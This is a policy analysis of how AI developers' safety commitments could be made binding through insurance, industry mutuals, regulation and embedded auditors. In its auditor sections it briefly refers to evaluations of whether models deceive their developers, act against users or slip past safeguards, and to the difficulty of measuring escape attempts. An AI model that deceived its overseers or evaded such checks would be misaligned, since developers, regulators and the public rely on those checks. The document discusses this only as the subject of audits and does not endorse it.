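A developer that proceeds in breach of a condition of cover loses that cover, which may be worth very little to it. OpenAI reportedly has no more than about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). The developer in the worked example gains $2 billion by proceeding even in the mild case, so it would readily give up $300 million of cover. If harm followed, the insurer could refuse the claim, and there might be nobody able to pay the victims.

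Conditions and exclusions also cause disputes. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024. A dispute over an exclusion for models that have passed a capability threshold could take as long to resolve.

If an insurer can refuse a claim because the developer broke a condition of coverage, it has no loss to recover, so a duty to pay damages for the breach adds little. A right to demand action from the developer is stronger because the insurer can use it before any harm occurs. The insurer pays for this right by discounting the developer's insurance, and the discount serves as the option premium.

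Cyber insurers already offer a mild version of this exchange. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes how they send applicants long security questionnaires and charge less for good safeguards. Allen cites a less favorable study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover but enforced their security requirements inconsistently. A strict insurer risks losing customers to a lenient one. That risk would be greater if the insurer required a pause, since a developer that would lose billions by pausing has more reason to switch insurers than a company that has to improve its passwords.

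### When the insurer bears a fifth of the harm

The original example assumed that the counterparty counted all the harm as its own. Suppose instead that an insurer bears one fifth of it, and so loses $0.2 billion in the mild case, $2 billion in the serious case and $6 billion in the severe case. At a strike price of $5 billion, the insurer would pay for a pause only in the severe case. The total expected gain falls from $3.2 billion to $2.0 billion because the developer proceeds in the serious case, where a pause would have been worth $4 billion.

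The two sides would also struggle to agree on a premium. The right to require a pause is worth only $0.2 billion to this insurer, which has a one-in-five chance of gaining $1 billion from it. The developer expects to lose $3 billion and would want at least that much off its insurance. Most of the benefit, $4.8 billion, goes to people outside the contract. Somebody acting for them, probably a government, would have to contribute at least $2.8 billion.

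Reducing the strike price to $1 billion would correct the insurer's choice. The insurer would pay $1 billion to avoid a loss of $2 billion or $6 billion, but not to avoid a loss of $0.2 billion, so the total would return to $3.2 billion. But the developer would need a discount of $5.3 billion, and the insurer would offer at most $1.3 billion, so the public contribution would have to rise to at least $4 billion.

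A coverage limit weakens the insurer's incentive even more than a fixed share does. An insurer with a $4 billion limit loses the same amount whether the harm is $4 billion or $30 billion, so it would never pay $5 billion to prevent either. The further the harm exceeds the limit, the smaller the share of it the insurer has a financial reason to prevent.

An insurer that can cancel the policy also has less reason to require a pause. In the severe case, the insurer saves $1 billion by paying $5 billion for a pause that prevents a $6 billion loss. If it cancels before the harm occurs, it avoids the whole $6 billion loss and refunds only the unused part of the premium. The developer can then continue without insurance. A right to require a pause is therefore credible only if the insurer cannot cancel while deciding whether to use it.

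The result changes if the law forbids a developer to proceed without insurance. The insurer could then simply charge for the risk. Suppose it charged exactly the loss it expected in each case, in billions of dollars:

| Case | Developer's gain from proceeding | Charge for full cover | Charge for one-fifth cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Serious | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Severe | 20 | 30 | 6 |

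With full cover, the developer would buy the insurance in the mild case and pause in the other two. This gives the best total, $3.2 billion, without a pause clause or a strike price. With one-fifth cover, the developer would buy the insurance and proceed in all three cases. The policy would have to cover more than 60 percent of the harm to stop the developer in the serious case, and more than two thirds to stop it in the severe case. The insurer would also need a good estimate of the harm.

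### What insurers would cover in 2026

Insurers were covering far less than that in 2026, and many were withdrawing. In January, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, began to let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions and that state commissioners approved more than 80 percent of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation could be enough to remove the cover.

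Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent coverage" and warns that insurers have not priced it. An insurer that does not know it covers a risk has no reason to ask for safeguards against it.

A few specialist firms sell insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, mostly to businesses that use AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million to customers that pass tests against its safety standard. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay when a model's accuracy or error rate is worse than an agreed level. Insurers can evidently base a contract on a measured property of a model, at least when the property is as simple as an error rate.

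The largest developers have much less cover than they might need. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million, which would pay for 1 percent of the harm in the severe case. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Because the owner bears the captive's losses, a captive cannot give the developer an independent reason to pause.

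Insurers hold back partly because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues note that three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, and they advise insurers, for now, to exclude failures of those models from ordinary business policies. The exclusion protects insurers' solvency, but it would leave the insurers of a developer's customers with little reason to press the developer for safeguards.

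Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes four policies:

- **Incident data.** A federal database would collect anonymous reports, and developers would have to disclose severe incidents.
- **Clearer exclusions.** Federal and state officials would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI.
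- **A federal backstop.** The government would pay for catastrophic losses above the amounts that insurers and the AI industry had to cover.
- **Licensed verifiers.** Private organizations would check AI systems against common standards under a public license.

The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the verifier proposal, sponsored Allen's work. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that developers would choose their own verifiers. Weil prefers compulsory liability insurance because insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment. Allen replies that the two can work together, because an insurer that relies on a verifier still has its own money at stake.

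An insurer's incentive to pay for a pause depends on the level of losses at which the government backstop begins. If the government took over losses above $1 billion, the insurer would have little reason to pay in either dangerous case. Allen would use federal money only for losses beyond what the industry's money covers, so that private companies kept a reason to prevent disasters.

### A mutual owned by the developers

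In September, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposed an insurer that would enforce safety standards, arrange peer review of incidents and pool safety research. The insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so the leading AI developers would in effect insure one another against catastrophe. Trout, Kvist and Dattani think the courts are too slow to manage these risks alone, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in investigations by experts. All three work at AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

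Mutual insurers have long both paid claims and promoted safety. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recall in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, which spread fire-prevention practices and encouraged people to build in brick.

A mutual could also solve the problem of an insurer bearing only a fifth of the harm. If five developers shared all losses equally, each would bear a fifth of the harm but also pay only a fifth of the strike price. In the serious case, each member would pay $1 billion to avoid a loss of $2 billion, so the mutual would require the pause. This works only if the mutual covers all the harm. With a low coverage limit, it would make the same mistakes as any other insurer.

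How firmly a mutual binds its members depends on what they owe after a loss. A mutual can build up a fund from premiums or call on members for more money after a disaster, as shipowners' mutuals do. Afroze uses these mutuals as a model for pooling the risks of businesses that use AI agents. Developers would probably need calls after a loss, because they are unlikely to set aside tens of billions of dollars in advance. The severe case would cost each of five equal members $6 billion. If a member could resign when called on to pay, its promise to contribute would be an option. The promise would be a forward only if the rules kept former members liable for losses from their time in the pool.

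The mutual could enforce its standards as other insurers do, by inspecting members, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover those that fell short. Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers require a detailed report on an incident before settling a major claim. This would oblige a developer to disclose what went wrong when it had the most reason to conceal it, since lawyers often suppress such findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

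Expulsion from the mutual is a serious threat only if a developer needs its coverage. Trout doubts that such an insurer would form without government action and suggests a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks and banning pure captives. Under that law, a developer that lost its coverage could also lose its right to proceed.

### The nuclear industry's pooled payments

American nuclear operators must already share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. The whole industry then pays up to about $13 billion, and the government backs both layers, according to Trout and colleagues. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, so the industry's layer, divided equally, would come to about $130 million per reactor.

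An operator owes its share even if its own plant is perfectly safe and the accident happened at a distant one. This duty is a forward contract with a trigger, and the trigger is fairly easy to verify because, as Allen points out, everyone knows where the reactors are. Congress has extended the act to 2065, so operators cannot expect it to expire soon.

The act requires operators to pay after an accident, but it does not require them to shut down before one. It affects safety indirectly, by giving each operator a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. The industry also has its own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout and colleagues consider critical to the industry's success in regulating itself.

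*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes similar shared liability for AI developers. In the version Lawfare published, the companies would be jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible developer could pay. Suppose the developer in the severe case could pay only $10 billion of the $30 billion in harm, and four rivals owed $5 billion each for the rest. If that outcome had a one-in-five chance of happening, each rival would have reason to spend up to $1 billion to prevent it. But shared liability does not by itself let a rival stop the dangerous model, so it would work better alongside a mutual that could require a pause.

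The size of the pool matters as much as the duty to pay. If AI insurance were compulsory, with the same two private layers totaling $13.5 billion, the insurer could charge developers for the risk as in the earlier table. In the serious case, the charge would be $10 billion and the developer would pause. In the severe case, the charge would be capped at $13.5 billion, and a developer that stood to gain $20 billion would pay it and proceed. To stop the developer in both cases, the private layers would have to exceed $20 billion. Allen mentions an industry pool in the low tens of billions, which might just be enough.

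Allen also warns that nuclear power is an imperfect analogy. A reactor accident happens in one place, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies that share no regulator. A law would have to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides.

### Could a pool of rivals last?

Some losses would exceed any pool. Trout and colleagues estimate the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States, more than 700 times Price-Anderson's private layers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Trout and colleagues expect these bonds to help only a little, because investors must put up the full amount in advance and demand a high return. The bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market.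 Trout and colleagues also mention Weil's proposal to award larger damages after near misses, to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. This seems better suited to the very largest risks, since the developer would pay while it and the courts still exist.

A pool of rivals might also judge its members unfairly. Developers could demand a pause to win a competitor's customers, or treat each other leniently because each expects to need the same treatment later. A strike price discourages the first abuse because the members would have to pay for the pause. Preventing the second requires inspectors who do not answer to any one member. The nuclear industry's success is only limited reassurance, since power stations in different regions rarely compete for customers, while AI developers compete constantly. Still, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police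 Itself* reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body together.

Insurers have little claims history to guide their prices, and the losses so far range from about 800 Canadian dollars for a chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But American insurers already have to estimate losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, as AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* points out. Trout and colleagues would base prices on tests of current systems, because AI changes so quickly that past claims become outdated. Their approach is more convincing for everyday errors than for catastrophes. Insurers also cannot test a model that its developer keeps private. Allen quotes the broker Gallagher Re's conclusion that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

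Developers could also leave the pool. The safest might leave because they were paying for others' risks, and the most reckless might leave because the standards had become expensive. Compulsory insurance would prevent both kinds of exit, but only for developers subject to the law. A foreign rival could stay outside the pool, which would make members less willing to accept strict standards.

### Matching the pledge to the loss

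Making a safeguard a condition of cover works well for everyday losses, such as an AI agent leaking a customer's data. The safeguard is usually cheap and the insurer can bear most of the harm, so losing the cover would cost the insured company more than complying. The company still has the option to skip the safeguard and lose its cover, but it seldom has much reason to do so.

For a disaster costing billions that insurers could still afford to cover, the insurer needs a right to require a pause. The strike price should match the insurer's share of the harm, and the insurer should not be able to cancel once the trigger occurs. A mutual insurer is better suited to hold this right than a commercial insurer with a low limit, if the mutual can collect from its members.

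Larger losses call for a forward that legally obliges developers to contribute after an accident, with no right to decline or resign. This would compensate victims and give developers a reason to monitor one another. But an insurer or pool cannot lose more than its limit, so when the potential harm is far above that limit, someone who also considers the harm beyond it should decide whether to pause.

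## Commitments to regulators and auditors

The public would bear any harm too large for insurers to cover, so governments have the strongest reason to weigh it. A government can also make a developer's own safety policy legally binding without paying for it, as California, New York and the European Union have done to different degrees. Auditors have no such power, but they may be the only outsiders able to tell whether the event that triggers a commitment has occurred. None of these arrangements is described in terms of options, so the comparisons with forwards and options are inference.

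### Safety policies with legal force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its framework, or misleads the public about following it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

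A statute needs no consideration to be binding, so SB 53 avoids one of the two problems that probably keep a safety policy from being a contract. The other problem remains, because the developer may still rewrite its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so it can change the framework before explaining why.

SB 53 also holds a developer only to the framework it writes to comply with the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The law was in force two months later, but it did not stop the company from dropping the voluntary policy's central promise.

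New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and now largely follows California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own policy allowed, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

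The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a 2025 code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, write a safety framework with their own criteria for acceptable risk, and promise to proceed only while a model meets them. They may revise the framework, but it must remain "state of the art", and they must send each version to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

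The AI Act also gives the Commission two powers that the American laws lack. First, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. This is a counterparty's option with a strike price of zero, although it doesn't cover training elsewhere. Second, if a developer offers safety commitments during talks over a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no grounds for further action. This exchange is the closest of these arrangements to a forward, because the developer gives up its freedom to amend the commitments and the Commission closes the case.

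| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| May the developer amend its framework? | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, but it must remain state of the art |
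| May the regulator withdraw a model? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

### A fine compared with an exit fee

In the worked example, an unpaid pause costs the developer $2 billion in the mild case, which is 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If each day of a six-month breach were a separate violation, the penalties would total about $180 million, less than a tenth of what the developer would gain by proceeding.

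The European fine, at 3 percent of annual revenue, is far larger. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's annual rate in November, it would be $1.5 billion. That is still less than the gain in the mild case, and the company would need revenue of about $667 billion for the fine to match the $20 billion at stake in the severe case. The Commission's power to remove a model from the market is probably the bigger threat, since the developer could lose its European revenue for as long as the order lasted.

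A fine of $1 billion should deter a developer more than an exit fee of $1 billion. A developer that pays the exit fee is free to proceed, while one that pays the fine must still obey the law and may face another penalty if it continues. Breaking the law can also alarm investors, employees and government customers.

But people can come to treat a small fine as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when day-care centers in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and the number did not fall when the centers dropped the fine. A company's board may reason differently from a busy parent, but it could still infer from a $1 million penalty that the state regards breaking a safety framework as a minor matter.

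### What a state could offer in return

If the commitment were a forward, the state would owe the developer something for pausing. Few regulators have billions of dollars to spend, but a state can offer other compensation, such as protection from lawsuits, faster approval of new models or permission to cooperate with competitors.

A developer that holds back a dangerous model faces no claims over its release, so protection from lawsuits, known as a safe harbor, is valuable only for the developer's other models. If the developer expected those models to cost it $5 billion in damages, full immunity would be worth as much as the strike price in the worked example. The people harmed by those models would in effect pay for the pause, and the developer would have less reason to make the models safe.

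OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for a federal law, rejects "blanket safe harbors" and calls for enforceable consequences when companies break their safety obligations. Khan (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization, calls this "a stance rather than a standard". The law would still have to specify the care a developer owes, who may sue, and whether following the rules gives immunity or only counts as evidence of due care. Immunity would have a fairly predictable value to a developer deciding whether to sign, while evidence of due care would be worth much less in advance because its effect would depend on a later court.

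OpenAI asks for one large benefit, which is that Congress override state laws regulating the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan warns that Congress might do this before federal standards and tests are ready, leaving a period when SB 53 no longer applied and its replacement did not yet work. In contract terms, OpenAI would receive its benefit before anyone had specified what it must do in return.

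Faster approval is valuable to a developer only if the state can withhold approval. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer could proceed without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

Khan points out that this rule constrains developers least when the agency is overloaded. Suppose CAISI could evaluate eight models a year on time and developers submitted twelve. Four would reach the public without a completed evaluation, and a developer with something to hide could submit its model during a busy month. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead of allowing automatic release. She also sees a legitimate reason for OpenAI's design, which is to avoid putting a single government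 censor between a company and the public. An agency that could delay forever could impose a pause without ever finding a model dangerous.

Anthropic proposed a different system eight days after OpenAI. According to Khan, it resembles aircraft certification, and the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The government, as counterparty, would hold an option with a strike price of zero. The promise of a decision within 30 days would then be a real benefit that the government could offer a developer in exchange for stronger commitments.

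The federal arrangements in 2026 were looser than either proposal. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary framework that the White House discussed with the leading companies in August. Developers may give the government a model for review for up to 30 days before release. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and a person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Since developers can decline to submit a model, they hold the option on whether it is reviewed.

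Members of Congress had begun work on firmer rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act around the time of OpenAI's blueprint, and Khan estimates that it implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. By August, Trahan was also co-sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework, according to Nolan. At the end of November, Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of possible legislation. The outline's five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing the frontier.

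### Holding a government to its side

A developer that accepts a duty in return for a government benefit risks having a later government withdraw that benefit. The leading American case on such bargains, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), came out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Federal regulators had persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over others whose debts exceeded their assets. In exchange, the regulators let the buyers count the shortfall as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, toward the capital they were legally required to hold. The buyers could write this asset off over 25 to 40 years.

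Congress sharply restricted the practice in 1989. Three institutions that had relied on it fell short of their capital requirements, and regulators seized two of them. All three sued, and the Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice Souter's main opinion reasoned that the regulators had promised to bear the cost if the law changed, not that Congress would leave it alone. Justice Scalia agreed with the result and quoted Holmes's remark about damages.

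A government can therefore probably get out of its side of a forward by paying damages. Suppose a developer paused in return for ten years of protection from certain lawsuits, and a new Congress repealed the protection in the third year. The developer might recover damages, but no court would order Congress to restore the old law. The money could also come too late. Glendale Federal, the only one of the three institutions to survive, secured about $381 million in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the rules, and an AI developer could lose its place in the industry in a small fraction of that time.

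Even this protection depended on agreements with regulators who had the authority to make them. Courts presume that an ordinary statute sets policy and does not create a contract, so a developer that relied only on a statutory safe harbor would probably have no claim if Congress repealed it. A signed agreement that put the cost of a change in the law on the government would be safer. The agreement could also suspend the developer's duty to pause if the government withdrew its side of the bargain. But the public would then lose the protection of a pause, so a government that cared about the danger should prefer to compensate the developer and keep the duty in force.

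### Permission to pause together

Permission to cooperate may be the most valuable thing a government can offer developers, since they cite competition as their main reason for not pausing alone. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement.

Public statements by several developers in favor of slowing down would usually be weak evidence of a conspiracy. A signed contract to pause together would be much stronger evidence, because it would prove the agreement that a plaintiff would otherwise have to infer. If a court found the joint pause illegal, American antitrust law would let private plaintiffs, such as customers, collect three times the losses they proved it had caused them.

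A government could remove this risk with a formal exemption, but competitors could use it to raise prices or keep out a new rival. Regulators could publish guidance instead, but that is a much weaker promise because an agency can revise it and customers can still sue.

In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share threat intelligence, testing methods, lessons from incidents and best practices, but it does not include agreements to stop training. A narrow exemption for such agreements could be limited to cases where an outside body has certified that a trigger occurred, and could expire after a few months unless that body renewed it. These limits would make it harder for developers to pass off an ordinary business agreement as a safety pause.

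### Keeping the option to regulate

A government that is unsure what to demand could delay the decision and use the time to prepare for it. Winter and Bullock recommend this in *Radical Optionality* for transformative AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They worry that strict rules written too early would be badly designed or drive development abroad. But a government that starts building expertise only once the danger is obvious may be too late to act well.

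Their proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing of new models, security standards for model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They argue that these measures would burden AI companies only negligibly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, which is like a premium paid for the right to choose later.

Paying for more staff differs from buying an option in a contract, because the developer has promised nothing and a legislature can regulate whether or not it has paid. The money lets the government use that power in time. The spending doesn't compensate the developer for a future pause, so the developer still has the same reason to resist when the government acts.

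One objection is that a right deters very little if nobody is ready to use it. In the severe case of the worked example, a developer would spend up to $15 billion on safety to avoid a pause it was certain the regulator would impose. If it thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the regulator would act, it would spend at most $1.5 billion. Years of monitoring without an intervention could persuade it that the chance was even lower.

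The objection has less force against the full proposal, which would give regulators flexible legal powers as well as information. It is stronger if a government provides only the information. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could become very good at recognizing a dangerous model and still have no way to stop its release. Conversely, an agency with the power to block a release but too few engineers to judge the model would either approve almost everything or block models out of caution.

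A regulator could make its right to halt training more credible by holding regular drills. It might require each developer to stop a training run for one day a year and prove to inspectors that it had done so. California's electricity customers had little such practice before the state's power crisis. The drills would at least show early which developers could not or would not comply.

### What developers have promised auditors

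Developers have promised auditors access to their systems and some freedom to publish the results. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had workspace and equipment in the company's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, noted that the company cannot veto their reports. It can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

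Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behavior, and Goodfire analyzes the inner workings of models. OpenAI can request redactions and publication delays.

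Those agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will spend six weeks studying a handful of models, some of OpenAI's alignment tests and the records of earlier runs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work.

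| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models and tests, with OpenAI deciding on any further requests | Limited by agreed rules, with advance approval for conversations with staff |
| What the developer may keep out of the report | Certain sensitive findings | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
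| What the auditor may disclose about the limits | Whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

The rule on internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. A developer may use a dangerous model for months before releasing it, and Transluce could not tell the public what it found in one. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It is useful for that committee to see them, though the foundation's financial stake in OpenAI gives it mixed incentives. Khan suggests that developers file unredacted versions of their own safety reports with a regulator, and an auditor's full findings could be filed there too.

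Conversations with employees are another weak point. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

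By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that the restrictions on Apollo could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding on whether models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect it if they did.

Either side can end these relationships fairly easily. OpenAI only has to let a pilot expire, and it has not yet settled the details of the fuller assessment that it and Transluce intend to begin in early 2027. Anthropic's promise of ongoing access has no stated end, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR and Transluce can also leave without losing a fee, because they take no payment for this work, although the companies supply computing resources.

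The main penalty a developer faces for backing out is bad publicity. An auditor can announce that it has lost access or that the developer removed evidence from a report. The rights to end access and to redact are therefore options that the developer can exercise by accepting damage to its reputation. That damage might be large for a company that sells itself as careful, and very small if every competitor imposes the same restrictions.

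### METR's redacted assessment

METR used these rights in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. They also examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

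Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The right to announce redactions did not stop Anthropic from making them. Anthropic may have acted in good faith, since keeping useful information from rivals may have made the race less dangerous, but readers cannot check whether each redaction served that purpose. The redacted material would also help them judge whether Anthropic had met its own threshold. An auditor working for a regulator could have passed the evidence to someone with a duty to act on it.

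Access to private documents did expose one important difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but that the company added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a contract with a trigger at exactly 2, the choice between those phrases could decide whether the developer had to pause.

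METR's own numbers would not have settled such a contract either. Its estimate of the growth in Anthropic's scores on a capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's threshold does not use this index, but suppose that a pledge did, and required a pause at a factor of 2:

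- If the best estimate counted, the developer could proceed, because 1.9 is below 2.
- If the developer had to show that the factor was below 2 with 95 percent confidence, it would have to pause, because the interval reaches 2.8.
- If the counterparty had to show that the factor was above 2 with the same confidence, the developer could proceed, because the interval starts at 1.5.

The contract would therefore have to specify the index, the method and the burden of proof. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this. She thinks auditors have a valuable role, but that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also do not yet make standardized claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Her objection applies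 more to a general promise that a model is safe than to a narrow trigger, such as a score on an agreed test.

### Who should demand the pause?

A good auditor knows more about the model than a regulator or an insurer does, which may be a reason, under Ayres and Goldbart's idea of the more efficient chooser, to give the auditor the right to demand a pause. But the auditor has no stake in the outcome that resembles H, V or K. A nonprofit auditor would not lose $30 billion in a catastrophe and could not pay a $5 billion strike price. If it wrongly demanded a pause in the mild case, it could not compensate the developer for the resulting $2 billion loss.

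An auditor's incentives could lead it to demand pauses too readily or too rarely. One that feared blame for missing a disaster might demand a pause at the slightest doubt, especially if the pause did it no harm. One that depended on the developer for access might never demand a pause, because the developer could respond by not inviting it back. Friendships could also influence an auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Khan raises the related problem of auditors hired and paid by the company they audit. METR avoids that conflict by refusing payment, but it still depends on companies for access.

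The power to demand a pause could also make the auditor worse at finding the facts. Employees might speak less freely to someone who could shut down their project, and the company would have more reason to limit what the auditor saw. Banks open their files to examiners only because the law requires it. The examiners work for a public agency that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR has no such agency behind it. Khan points out that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could conduct the assessments itself instead of creating a market of private auditors.

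A private auditor can still have a powerful role without holding the option. A pledge could make the auditor's written finding the trigger, and give the right to demand a pause to a regulator or to a mutual insurer of the kind Trout and colleagues propose. The auditor would answer a factual question, and a body that bears the harm or represents those harmed would decide whether to use that right. Under a forward, the finding would bring the duty into force without anyone having to decide.

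For this to work, the developer must not be able to dismiss the auditor shortly before an important test. The contract could appoint the auditor for a fixed term of several years and let the counterparty choose a replacement. It should also specify what happens if the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, as could happen in Apollo's pilot. If the developer's duty begins only after a positive finding, the developer benefits from restricting access so that the auditor cannot make one. The contract could instead treat the trigger as met whenever the developer refuses access that the auditor has certified as necessary. A developer that wanted to proceed would then have a reason to grant access.
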